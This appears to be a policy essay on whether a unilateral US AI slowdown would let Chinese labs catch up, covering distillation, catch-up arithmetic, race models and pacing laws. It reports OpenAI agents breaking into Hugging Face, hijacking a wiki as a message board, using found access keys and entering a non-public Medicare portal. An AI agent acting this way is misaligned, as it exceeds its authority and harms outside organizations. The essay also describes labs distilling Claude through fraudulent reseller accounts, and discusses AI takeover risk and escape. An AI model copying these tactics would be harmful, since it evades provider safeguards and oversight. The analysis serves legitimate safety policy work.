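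Reinforcement learning is harder to copy, because a model learns best from its own attempts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by an employee of the AI company Zyphra, therefore argues that losing access to American models would not slow Chinese labs much. Distilled examples give a model a good start, but the large jumps in ability come from reinforcement learning, which each lab must do for itself. DeepSeek's R1 paper showed that a model could learn to reason without such examples, although less efficiently and with somewhat odd results.

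This argument leaves out the help that the leader's models can give with reinforcement learning too. According to the essay, the real bottlenecks at that stage are reliable grading and varied exercises that a model can't cheat on. A strong model can produce exercises and grade attempts, and Anthropic found distillers using Claude for both. Losing that help would probably hurt followers more than the essay implies, though a lab could replace it with its own models or human experts.

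Distillation also works less well when the student is much smaller than the teacher. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on R1's outputs. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Students can also do worse on tasks that need broad factual knowledge, or on tests their developers did not have in mind.

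According to a White House memorandum of April 2026, models made by unauthorized distillation don't match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was true a few months earlier but is no longer always true, citing the hacking ability of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet once outperformed the larger Claude Opus, mainly because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus. A distilled model can therefore outperform the model it was distilled from in some areas, so a leader that stopped could not count on distillers stopping at its level.

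### The campaigns Anthropic reported

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, replies that steer around politically censored subjects |
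| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, which spread requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic identified the companies mainly from internet addresses and technical data attached to the requests. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer and write it out step by step, which produced training data for a reasoning model.

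Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is small but direct evidence of how a follower responds to a leader's release. MiniMax evidently thought the new model was worth copying immediately, and if Anthropic had paused, MiniMax would have had no new model to switch to.

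Anthropic concluded that the rapid advances of these labs "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models." Its evidence of copying is detailed, but it did not measure how much the copying improved any lab's models. Anthropic also competes with these labs, and it argued that its findings strengthen the case for export controls, which it has long supported.

Lambert tried to judge the effect from the amount of text. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he put the total at 150 to 400 billion tokens, nearly all of it going to MiniMax and Moonshot. That much text could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. For comparison, the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 used a fine-tuning set of about 20 billion tokens. Lambert dismissed DeepSeek's share as negligible, but at the lengths he assumed it would be 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, and Epoch AI notes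 that about 4 billion are enough to distill R1. He may well be right about DeepSeek, because grading tasks are probably much shorter than 10,000 tokens, but token counts alone aren't enough to establish it.

### How much distillation helps

The best measurements of distillation come from public models. After DeepSeek trained them on R1's outputs, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models reached GPQA scores that would otherwise have needed several times more pre-training compute. Their scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, would have needed a hundred times more or beyond. This gap between the tests suggests that distillation can raise particular scores much more than general ability. Across a wider range of tests, Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one of the methods behind that result.

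Epoch AI guesses from this patchy evidence that distillation lets a lab use several times less compute, which is not enough to overcome a tenfold disadvantage. Parrack gives a smaller ratio of 3.5 between leading labs, and the same saving could cover most of that difference.

CNAS argues that Chinese companies would not run such elaborate campaigns for little gain, which would be "a remarkable strategic error." That shows the campaigns are worth their low cost, but not that the companies couldn't manage without them. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* reports that Zyphra also prefers distilling to hiring people because it is far cheaper. American labs pay human experts, through firms such as Scale and Mercor, to write out the kind of reasoning that Chinese labs take from American models, and China has plenty of experts who could do the same work. CNAS sees the weakness of China's market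 for expert data as a sign of dependence on distillation, but the market could equally be weak because distillation is cheaper.

Chinese sources suggest that the country's AI companies depend on distillation. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) surveyed Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 and concluded that distillation had become essential to the rise of Chinese models. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University quoted by CNAS, said Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts." Chinese researchers have less reason than American companies to exaggerate this dependence.

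Dependence on distillation probably varies between companies. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* points out that the three companies Anthropic named are all independent labs, which are short of good data. Labs inside Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent can draw on data from their parent companies' other businesses. But according to CNAS, Zhang, the former ByteDance researcher, appeared to confirm that distillation is widespread. Independent labs also publish open-weight models, which other Chinese labs can distill without using an American model.

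A proper test of how much distillation helps would involve training the same Chinese model twice, with and without distilled data. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing benchmark scores doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming than in abstract puzzles, but that could mean either that programming skill is easier to distill or just that Chinese companies care more about it.

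### What followers would do in a pause

Shortly after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the independent researcher Gavin Leech published a rough estimate of how much of its capabilities came from American models and how much from Moonshot's own work. *America First*, an essay about pacing, concludes that if Leech's estimate is roughly right, a slowdown by American labs alone would probably slow open models everywhere, without a treaty. The essay describes this as speculation and notes that Leech's confidence in the estimate is unclear. It recommends regularly measuring how much of each foreign model derives from American ones.

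Even an exact figure for the share of a model's abilities that came from Claude would not show how much its developer would lose without Claude. Moonshot could make up some of the loss by hiring experts, generating more data with its own models or distilling other Chinese models. In the illustration above, h would rise once copying stopped helping. It might rise further if Beijing saw a chance to take the lead. Epoch AI already sees signs in the latest Five-Year Plan that China wants to push harder on advanced AI.

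China's record is not enough to determine how large h is now. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI's index, and China's lag has been fairly persistent. That pattern would appear if China got much of its speed from the leader, but also if it progressed independently with a steady fraction of the leader's compute, which is how Epoch's newsletter explains it. The crackdown on distillation that Ahmed mentions could have helped test which explanation is right, but it coincided with chip shortages, so its effect is hard to isolate.

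Premise 3 still holds on this evidence, with a qualification. Chinese companies have capable researchers, a growing supply of chips and many American models and methods to learn from, so they would very likely catch up with a leader that stopped for long enough. The evidence gives much less reason to think that they would catch up at their present speed, or that they would then pass the leader and continue at that speed.

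The outcome would also depend on what the leader stopped. If American companies delayed their releases but kept developing in private, distillers would have less to copy and the American lead would grow, as *America First* observes. But the frontier would keep moving, and safety researchers would gain none of the time the pause was supposed to give them. Stopping development and cutting off distillers would gain the most time, as the last column of the table shows. Lambert thinks cutting them off completely is close to impossible while companies sell access to their best models, and he expects no leading lab to give up that business soon.

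## How much time a pause by one country buys

Published estimates of T, the length of slowdown needed for safety work, range from about a year to several decades. A ten-month pause would provide most of the time needed if T is a year, but very little if T is a decade. People who agree about how fast China would catch up can therefore still disagree about whether it is worthwhile for one country to pause alone.

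### Estimates of the slowdown needed

The shortest figure is the "extra year or two" Amodei hopes for before models reach critical levels of capability. He wants that time now because AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI helps build the next generation of models. He considers so short a period useful because he believes the size of the risks depends heavily on how developers build AI. "With the right choices, we can make them very small," Amodei wrote in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarizes this position as operational excellence plus a moderate amount of caution, and complains that Amodei asserts it without really arguing for it.

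Lifland wants many years because he sets a higher standard. He wants developers to know "with high confidence" how to align superintelligent AI, meaning how to ensure that AI far more capable than people reliably does what people intend. He doesn't think developers will know this within a year or two, even allowing for what he calls AI companies' nebulous plans to speed up safety research with AI.

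In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft a treaty for a halt with no fixed end, which could last for decades. They concede that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they argue for a longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and governments that have prepared for a long halt can end it early. The halt would also give governments time to deal with mass unemployment and concentration of power, which might take years even if alignment turned out to be easy. One possible condition for lifting the restrictions is a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems, which would rule out a short pause.

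Whether safety research would take a year or decades depends largely on whether AI can do it. Scher and colleagues accept that handing the research to AI might work if companies were far more careful than they are today, but they think it would be an irresponsible gamble. The first AI systems able to do such research may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones are more dangerous to build. The systems may also be misaligned, in which case researchers would have to get honest work from them against their inclinations.

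Some researchers don't treat T as a single number. Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sets out plans for different amounts of political will. Strong international cooperation would allow about ten years for safety work, action by the US government one to three years, and a leading company acting alone two to nine months. Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of an AI takeover run from 7% in the best case to 75% in the worst. The cases also differ in how much care people take, so time alone doesn't explain the difference in risk. But if risk falls gradually with more time, a pause shorter than T still has some value.

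All these figures are judgments. Nobody has calculated any of them from a list of research problems and the time each would take, and it is hard to see how anyone could at present.

### Calculating the catch-up time

The time that a pause buys is easier to calculate. Let D be the leader's distance ahead in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and let F and L be the speeds of the follower and the leader in points a year. If the leader stops, the follower draws level after

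D / F years.

If the leader slows to a fraction s of its usual speed, it still gains sL points a year, so the gap shrinks by only F − sL. The follower then draws level after

D / (F − sL) years.

If sL is equal to F or larger, the gap never closes.

Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174 and Kimi K3.1 Pro about 162, so the United States' lead, D, is 12 points. If both countries would otherwise gain 14 points a year, the recent pace at the frontier, and the United States stops completely, China draws level in 12/14 of a year, or about 10 months. If the United States continues at half speed instead, its lead lasts 12/7 years, or about 21 months.

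Slowing to half speed delays dangerous capabilities by about as much as a full stop, even though the slowdown lasts twice as long. During those 21 months the leader advances by 12 points, which would have taken it 10 months at full speed. It therefore reaches any given level about 10 months later than it would have by racing. With equal speeds, the leader can take this delay all at once or spread it out, but it can't increase the total.

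The result changes if the follower slows down once it has nothing new to copy. The table shows what happens if F falls by half.

| Leader | Follower's speed, points a year | Months until the follower draws level | Delay in reaching dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 14 | 10 | 10 months |
| Half speed | 14 | 21 | 10 months |
| Stops | 7 | 21 | 21 months |
| Half speed | 7 | never | half a month for every month |

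For a full stop, the follower's independent speed (F) matters as much as the gap (D), since halving F or doubling D extends the pause from 10 months to 21. For a slowdown, F matters more. Doubling the gap to 24 points would let the leader run at half speed for 41 months, while halving F would let the leader do so indefinitely. Yet most of the public argument is about the gap, which researchers can measure, and very little is about the follower's independent speed.

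Ten months is nearly enough to meet Amodei's lower figure of one year, but it is less than half of his upper figure of two years. If the follower's speed halves, a full pause covers the first year easily and most of the second. Running at half speed would also work in that case, but a two-year delay would take four years to build up.

A full stop would not provide Lifland's "many years" on any of these numbers. If "many" means five, the stop would require a follower that gained no more than 2.4 points a year by itself, about a sixth of the present pace. For a halt of 20 years, which MIRI's researchers consider possible, the limit is 0.6 points a year. The last row of the table could in principle provide five years of delay, but only if neither country changed its speed for ten years, which seems very unlikely.

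Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimated in 2025 that an American pause might buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They thought an agreement between only the United States and China would probably last just a couple of years before someone else caught up with both, which is why they want their proposed treaty to include every country.

### What waiting periods would delay

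Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would use only part of the lead. Lifland and his colleagues tested it and a shorter one in their forecasting model, which simulates how fast AI takes over AI research. They generously assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to an AI model.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
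|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These estimates are medians of very wide ranges. Anthropic has committed to trying the 14-day version as an experiment. In the same model, postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continued caused a delay of only two or three days, though Lifland suspects this is slightly too low.

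A delay of two to five months would use up only part of a ten-month lead, and Mowshowitz reports that Amodei argues the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But five months is less than half of the shortest slowdown Amodei hopes for. His draft would let a government agency lengthen the waiting period substantially, and the agency would have to do so to gain a full year.

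### Where the calculation can fail

The ten-month figure depends on the date used. The same formula gave six months on the day Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, when the gap was seven points. Fable 5.2 raised the result to ten months two and a half weeks later. A three-point measurement error in D would also change the result by about two and a half months.

The index has no natural unit, so going from 162 to 174 may not take the same amount of work as going from 150 to 162. A Chinese company short of chips might manage the first few points easily and then slow down. Parrack thinks the real American advantage is compute, not a few months of research, and a compute lead would show up mainly in F.

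Both speeds are likely to change. If AI-driven research doubled the leader's speed to 28 points a year and left the follower's alone, the gap would grow from 12 points to 26 in a year. If the leader then stopped completely, the follower would need 22 months to catch up. AI-driven research can also shorten the time a pause buys. As the follower approached the leader's present level, it would have models nearly as useful for research as the ones that sped up the leader. If its speed doubled for the last six points of a 12-point gap, it would catch up in under eight months instead of ten.

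The leading country might also insist on keeping part of its lead. If the United States wanted to stay five points ahead, it could give up only seven points of its 12-point lead, and a complete pause would have to end after six months.

### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

The gap may also affect how carefully developers behave. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies this with a simple game in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI.

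Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions p between 0 (none) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of c − p wins, so precautions reduce a team's chance of finishing first. The winner's AI works safely with probability p and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large μ means ability matters more than willingness to take risks.

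Armstrong and colleagues then look for an equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own precautions. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team reduces p by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth pe. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now faces extra risk, which costs ε/n. The two effects balance when

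p = μ / (en),

or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. Adding teams or enmity therefore lowers precautions.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and what matters is its lead over the second team, Δ. The second team could win by reducing its own precautions to just below p − Δ. It would then succeed with probability p − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect p(1 − e). Undercutting stops being worthwhile when these are equal, which gives

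p = Δ / e,

again with a maximum of 1. A leader with a small lead takes few precautions, because otherwise the second team would overtake it.

With e = 1 and μ = 2, the paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What teams know | 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams make disaster more likely in every row here, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is large. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Lower enmity (e) always reduces the risk. With five teams and full information, halving e reduces the chance of disaster from 67% to 45%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest merging teams, building trust between them, and reaching agreements that would let everyone leave the dangerous equilibrium.

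Their most surprising result is that the race is safest when teams don't know how they compare with their rivals, because no team can see a close rival to undercut on safety. Real developers can't go back to that, since they publish benchmark scores and watch one another's releases, so the case with full information is probably closest to the present race.

On this model, a pause by the leader is risky if it fails to produce an agreement, because it reduces Δ and leaves both sides less room for precautions when the race resumes. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports a similar result for states developing a dangerous military technology. In its model, races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage in performance greatly raises the chance of winning.

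*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 laboratory study, adds a little experimental support. Participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, which gives a leader some reason to hope that a rival would return its restraint. But people playing a simplified game are a weak guide to how governments behave.

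In the 2013 model, teams choose their precautions once, so no one can pause, watch what a rival does, and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms instead choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a full race, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

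If that risk is low, the firms race, and two firms that are level can't sustain a joint slowdown. If it is high, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. In between, racing and pacing are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In this middle range, an agreement could shift the firms from racing to pacing by changing those expectations, without either side acting against its own interest.

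Knowing a rival's position makes a one-time race more dangerous, but when firms can respond to each other, it can help sustain a slowdown that both have begun. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model, probably because a firm has to see that its rival has slowed before it can reward the rival by slowing too.

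### Spending the lead early or late

A leader that can delay for only ten months in total has to decide when to use them. An early, weak pause may do little for safety and still let followers narrow the gap, leaving the leader less time to slow down when the danger is greatest. If the leader and followers move at the same speed, each month of delay shortens the lead by a month whenever the leader takes it, so the choice depends on when a month of delay would help safety research most.

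The case for delaying the pause is that AI will speed up that research. Suppose the necessary work would take human researchers four years. If the leader pauses when AI makes them one and a half times as fast, ten months yields 15 months' worth of work. If it pauses when AI makes them five times as fast, the same ten months yields 50 months' worth, enough to finish. These multipliers are invented, but the example illustrates why T isn't fixed either. It shrinks as the available AI improves, provided people can trust the AI's work.

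The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of the roadmap, applies this reasoning to a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. By default, the company keeps developing its AI until, with enough further alignment work, the AI could automate both AI research and safety research. The company then pauses and uses most of its lead to make that AI trustworthy. It saves some of the lead because the AI systems that take over the work will also need time.

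This plan assumes that the danger before the pause is fairly low. According to the summary, the original does not state this assumption. The plan is also meant for people who have very little time, and its proponents think an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows it.

Scher and colleagues reject waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a leader that plans to stop at the last safe moment may stop too late. Once a dangerous model exists, governments also have to control who runs it, not just training, and that would require much more intrusive monitoring. A late pause would also be of little use as the signal Lifland wants to send China, because the race would be nearly over.

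Saving a lead for a later pause is also risky, because a theft or one strong Chinese release could remove much of the lead before the pause began. A leader would have more reason to pause now if it expected its lead to shrink anyway, and more reason to wait if it expected AI-driven research to widen the lead.

American companies could slow down early and lose almost none of their lead in one situation that the *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* describes. If they guard their models and algorithms badly, and China advances mainly by using what leaks out, their slowing down also slows China. The roadmap suggests that American companies could then go only as fast as China would by itself. In the formula, this is the case where sL equals F, and the gap never closes.

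Waiting also works only if the leader stops when the time comes. The roadmap predicts that companies will push capabilities too quickly and pass the point where they should have paused.

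## The case for slowing down without an agreement

If the United States stopped developing AI altogether, China would catch up in about ten months. But most proposals for restraint would only make development slightly more expensive or somewhat slower. Whether the United States could do that and keep its lead depends at least as much on how many chips it has as on how many months ahead it is.

### What safety rules cost

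Alexander estimated on Astral Codex Ten that safety rules would add 1–2% to the cost of training a model. He started with METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities. He put their yearly budgets at $5 million and $15 million, and allowed $25 million for OpenAI to do similar work at its higher salaries. He guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1%. The rest of the 1–2% comes from staff time, delay and possible later rules.

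Alexander treats a tenfold advantage in compute as a lead of one to two years. If the lead is proportional to the logarithm of that advantage, a rule that raises costs by 2% shortens the United States' lead by less than a week. He concedes that he could be wrong by a factor of ten, and that there could be ten such rules, so the table includes those cases.

| Rise in training costs | What remains of a tenfold advantage | Time lost |
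|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| 10% | 9.1 times | 2 to 4 weeks |
| 100% (ten rules at 10% each) | 5 times | 4 to 7 months |

The loss in the last row would be serious, but the bills that Alexander examined, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, would cause a much smaller one. The tenfold figure may be too high. In 2025, RAND put the United States' share of computing capacity at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of about six, and Wang's essay for the Hoover Institution puts it at seven. A lower ratio means a shorter lead, but a 2% rise in costs still reduces that lead by only a few days.

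A bigger weakness is that the estimate expresses delay as a monetary cost. A cheap test can delay a model for weeks if developers have to wait for the result. They usually don't have to, because they can work on the next model while testers examine the last one. A law that made them wait would cost far more than 2%.

Alexander also limits his claim to rules for the companies that build frontier models. It does not cover laws like Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions to assess every year whether it discriminates. Such laws apply to small organizations and may discourage them from using AI at all. Alexander thinks China has its best chance of winning in practical uses of AI, such as factories and drones, so he considers these laws a greater risk to America's position than safety rules.

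Some safety rules could lengthen the lead. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and precautions that stop an AI from hacking its way out of a company's systems also help keep spies from stealing it. Theft could set the United States back by months and the rules by days, so a small reduction in the chance of theft would make up for the delay. But requiring companies to report on their security doesn't guarantee that it meets any particular standard.

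### Parrack's case for pacing

Parrack, writing for the research organization Forethought, makes the stronger claim that the United States can pace its AI research without endangering its national security. Companies would run this research below full speed, for example under a cap on the compute they use for it, and would keep selling their models. Parrack assumes that pacing is good for safety. He concludes that it would not endanger national security because the country's real advantage is a lead of several years in compute, not a few months in research.

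Parrack's first argument is that hurrying wastes time. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, collected US Census data with access keys they found online, and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents. Parrack writes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI, at least, by weeks to months, and that working at a steadier pace might bring as much progress as rushing.

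That is plausible for a mild slowdown. A company running at 90% of full speed loses about five weeks a year, which it could recover by avoiding one bad setback. At half speed it loses six months a year, and OpenAI's troubles probably delayed it by less than that. A slower company also might not have avoided them.

The second argument is about theft. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can copy the models or the algorithms behind them overnight. Slowing down therefore shortens the lead but also protects it, provided companies use the time to secure their models and algorithms.

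The case rests mostly on compute. The United States has about nine times as much as China, and a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. More compute lets a company run more experiments at once and employ more AI researchers, but because some steps have to wait for others, research speed grows less than compute does. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute gives about 1.9 times the speed when the two companies' models are equally capable. The table assumes that speed is proportional to the square root of compute, which gives nearly the same figure (1.87), and that the Chinese company uses all its compute for research.

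| Share of its compute that the American company uses for research | Research compute compared with the Chinese company | Research speed compared with the Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 57% | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 29% | equal | equal |

On these figures, an American company could match its Chinese rival's research with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers. If it used a little over half for research, it could still pull ahead.

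If American companies did research 1.9 times as fast as Chinese companies, their lead should have grown steadily, but China has mostly stayed several months behind. Chinese companies may have kept pace by copying, getting about half their speed from American models and methods. If so, American companies could slow to about half speed without Chinese companies passing them by much. The other explanation is that the 1.9 estimate is too high, in which case the United States has less room to slow down.

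Parrack's last argument is that the United States would stay stronger even if Chinese models became just as good, because it could run about nine times as many of them. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left as China for everything else (8.5 units against 0.5, counting China's total as 1). If three American companies each matched it separately, the United States would have 15 times as much left. But as Alexander's remarks about factories and drones suggest, a country with more chips can run more AI workers and still may be slower to put them to use.

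### Three ways the compute argument could fail

Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States couldn't, if export controls failed, and if the United States accidentally lost its lead.

Pooling is a serious threat because the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, but the leading American company has 3.5 times as much as the leading Chinese one. If China's leading company holds less than about 29% of the country's AI compute, a single national project would have more compute than the leading American company. American companies could pool their compute too, but competition law and rivalry make that hard without government help. Imperfect teamwork would also slow a pooled Chinese project.

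A failure of export controls would do more damage. Alexander cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress that selling China advanced chips could cut the American advantage to about twofold. If each American company's advantage shrank in proportion, leading Chinese companies would have slightly more compute than their American rivals, and by Parrack's argument, pacing would no longer be safe.

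The press often raises the fear of losing the AI lead for good. In *The AI danger that matters most?*, the Washington Post columnist Marc Thiessen (2026) quotes Chris Brose, president of the defense company Anduril, on how AI differs from the missile race. Brose argues that a country that fell behind in missiles could build more, but one that falls behind in AI might never catch up, because better models build better models.

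This is a good reason not to let a rival get far ahead, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Thiessen's. If China caught up, American companies would have equally good models and 3.5 times as much compute, and on Parrack's figures they would pull ahead again once they returned to full speed. The US would lose its lead permanently only if China's models gave it a research advantage greater than the American advantage in chips. That could happen if progress became very fast and Washington noticed late, so a country that slows down needs good information about its rivals and a way to speed up quickly.

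Thiessen's column also argues against a freeze, which Parrack does not recommend. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes a freeze from pacing, which lets a country go faster or slower as the danger changes. He considers it a blunder to halt and later resume from a worse position. He also complains that nobody has settled what pacing means in practice, which lets its supporters claim benefits that no actual mechanism would deliver.

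### From Amodei's three steps to a law

Amodei's programme is the most detailed plan from the head of a frontier company. In September Amodei proposed three steps.

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. They check that it keeps its safety commitments and they report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. Some of this is legally difficult without government support.
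3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic adopted only the first step on its own. Evaluators don't slow development, so this step gives up almost none of the lead. Later limits would need someone inside the companies to check that they are followed. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since advocated similar steps across the industry, but he still wants a law that requires them.

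His November essay outlines that law. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and lists five parts.

- Companies would assess the risks of each frontier model when training or internal use begins, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and the government could block a release or a model's use inside the company.
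- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company.
- Companies would wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to improve its successors.
- Beyond certain levels of capability, a company could not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that compliance should not shield companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. The first three parts resemble the rules whose cost Alexander estimated, though the power to block a model could cost much more than 2%. The fourth would shorten the lead by a few months at most. The delay from the fifth has no fixed limit, because a company that couldn't make a model safe enough would have to stop there.

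A national law of this kind has an advantage over a promise by one company. Amodei notes that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies from one another, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A company that slows down alone can therefore be overtaken by an American rival long before a Chinese one catches up. A law removes that problem without a treaty, leaving the United States to worry only about China catching up.

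Critics have proposed stricter laws. *How to pace the US frontier*, from Lifland's AI Futures Project, offers four options: a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for serving customers and for published safety research, a ban on using models less than about nine months old for AI research, and a limit on the risk each company may create. Its illustrative figures put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if development runs at full speed and around 40% if the United States limits risk alone while staying ahead of China. On those figures, domestic pacing is well worth doing but still leaves a very high risk, so the group wants it to lead to an international deal.

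Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of compute that companies use to advance AI's capabilities. Companies would log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by whether they advance capabilities, and publish the shares after an outside audit. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its compute to advance capabilities. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by about a year. Under the square-root rule, the cap would slow the example company's research to about 48% of its former speed. That is slightly below the 53% that would match a Chinese rival on Parrack's estimate, so the cap would slow the company slightly more than Parrack's argument allows. Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to put a more durable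 policy in place.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes further than any of these. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and Congress has not passed it. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, and pause advanced development. If it bound only American companies, China could catch up within about a year and then keep advancing. Preventing the banned systems from being built anywhere would also require an agreement or some other way to slow China.

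### What the companies have done

Companies have been more willing to accept short delays than open-ended commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported that critics cited that decision in a November statement calling Anthropic unsafe. Amodei still writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but that leaves the judgment to the company.

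Anthropic's new measures are narrower, and Amodei calls them experiments. They sit alongside the interruptions at OpenAI that Parrack describes.

| Measure | What it restricts | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's waiting period | Using a new frontier model to make later ones more capable | 14 days after training each model |
| Anthropic's training delay | Start of pretraining for its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
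| Anthropic's release hold | General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve |
| OpenAI's pauses and cancelled release | Training, and the release of one model | Weeks to months, together with failed training runs |

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic's existing models remain available. The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. It has put its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, so it is using some of the time as Parrack recommends.

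There is little sign so far that Chinese rivals gained from these holds. OpenAI still had the strongest model on Epoch's index in late October, after its September troubles. Anthropic, another American company, then overtook it, though nothing shows that the pauses were the reason. The American lead over China grew from seven points to 12. Anthropic's own delay is too recent to judge. Its next model would not have been ready by early December anyway, so any setback from the delay will appear only in 2027.

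Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day the delay was announced. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that investors will punish a company for any slowdown.

Amodei expects such steps to influence rivals through what he calls a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. This could work among American companies that compete for the same staff. It is much less likely to influence Chinese companies, most of which recruit from a different pool. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also speeds up the race to superintelligence by competing in it, and that even the best practices it sets are far from adequate.

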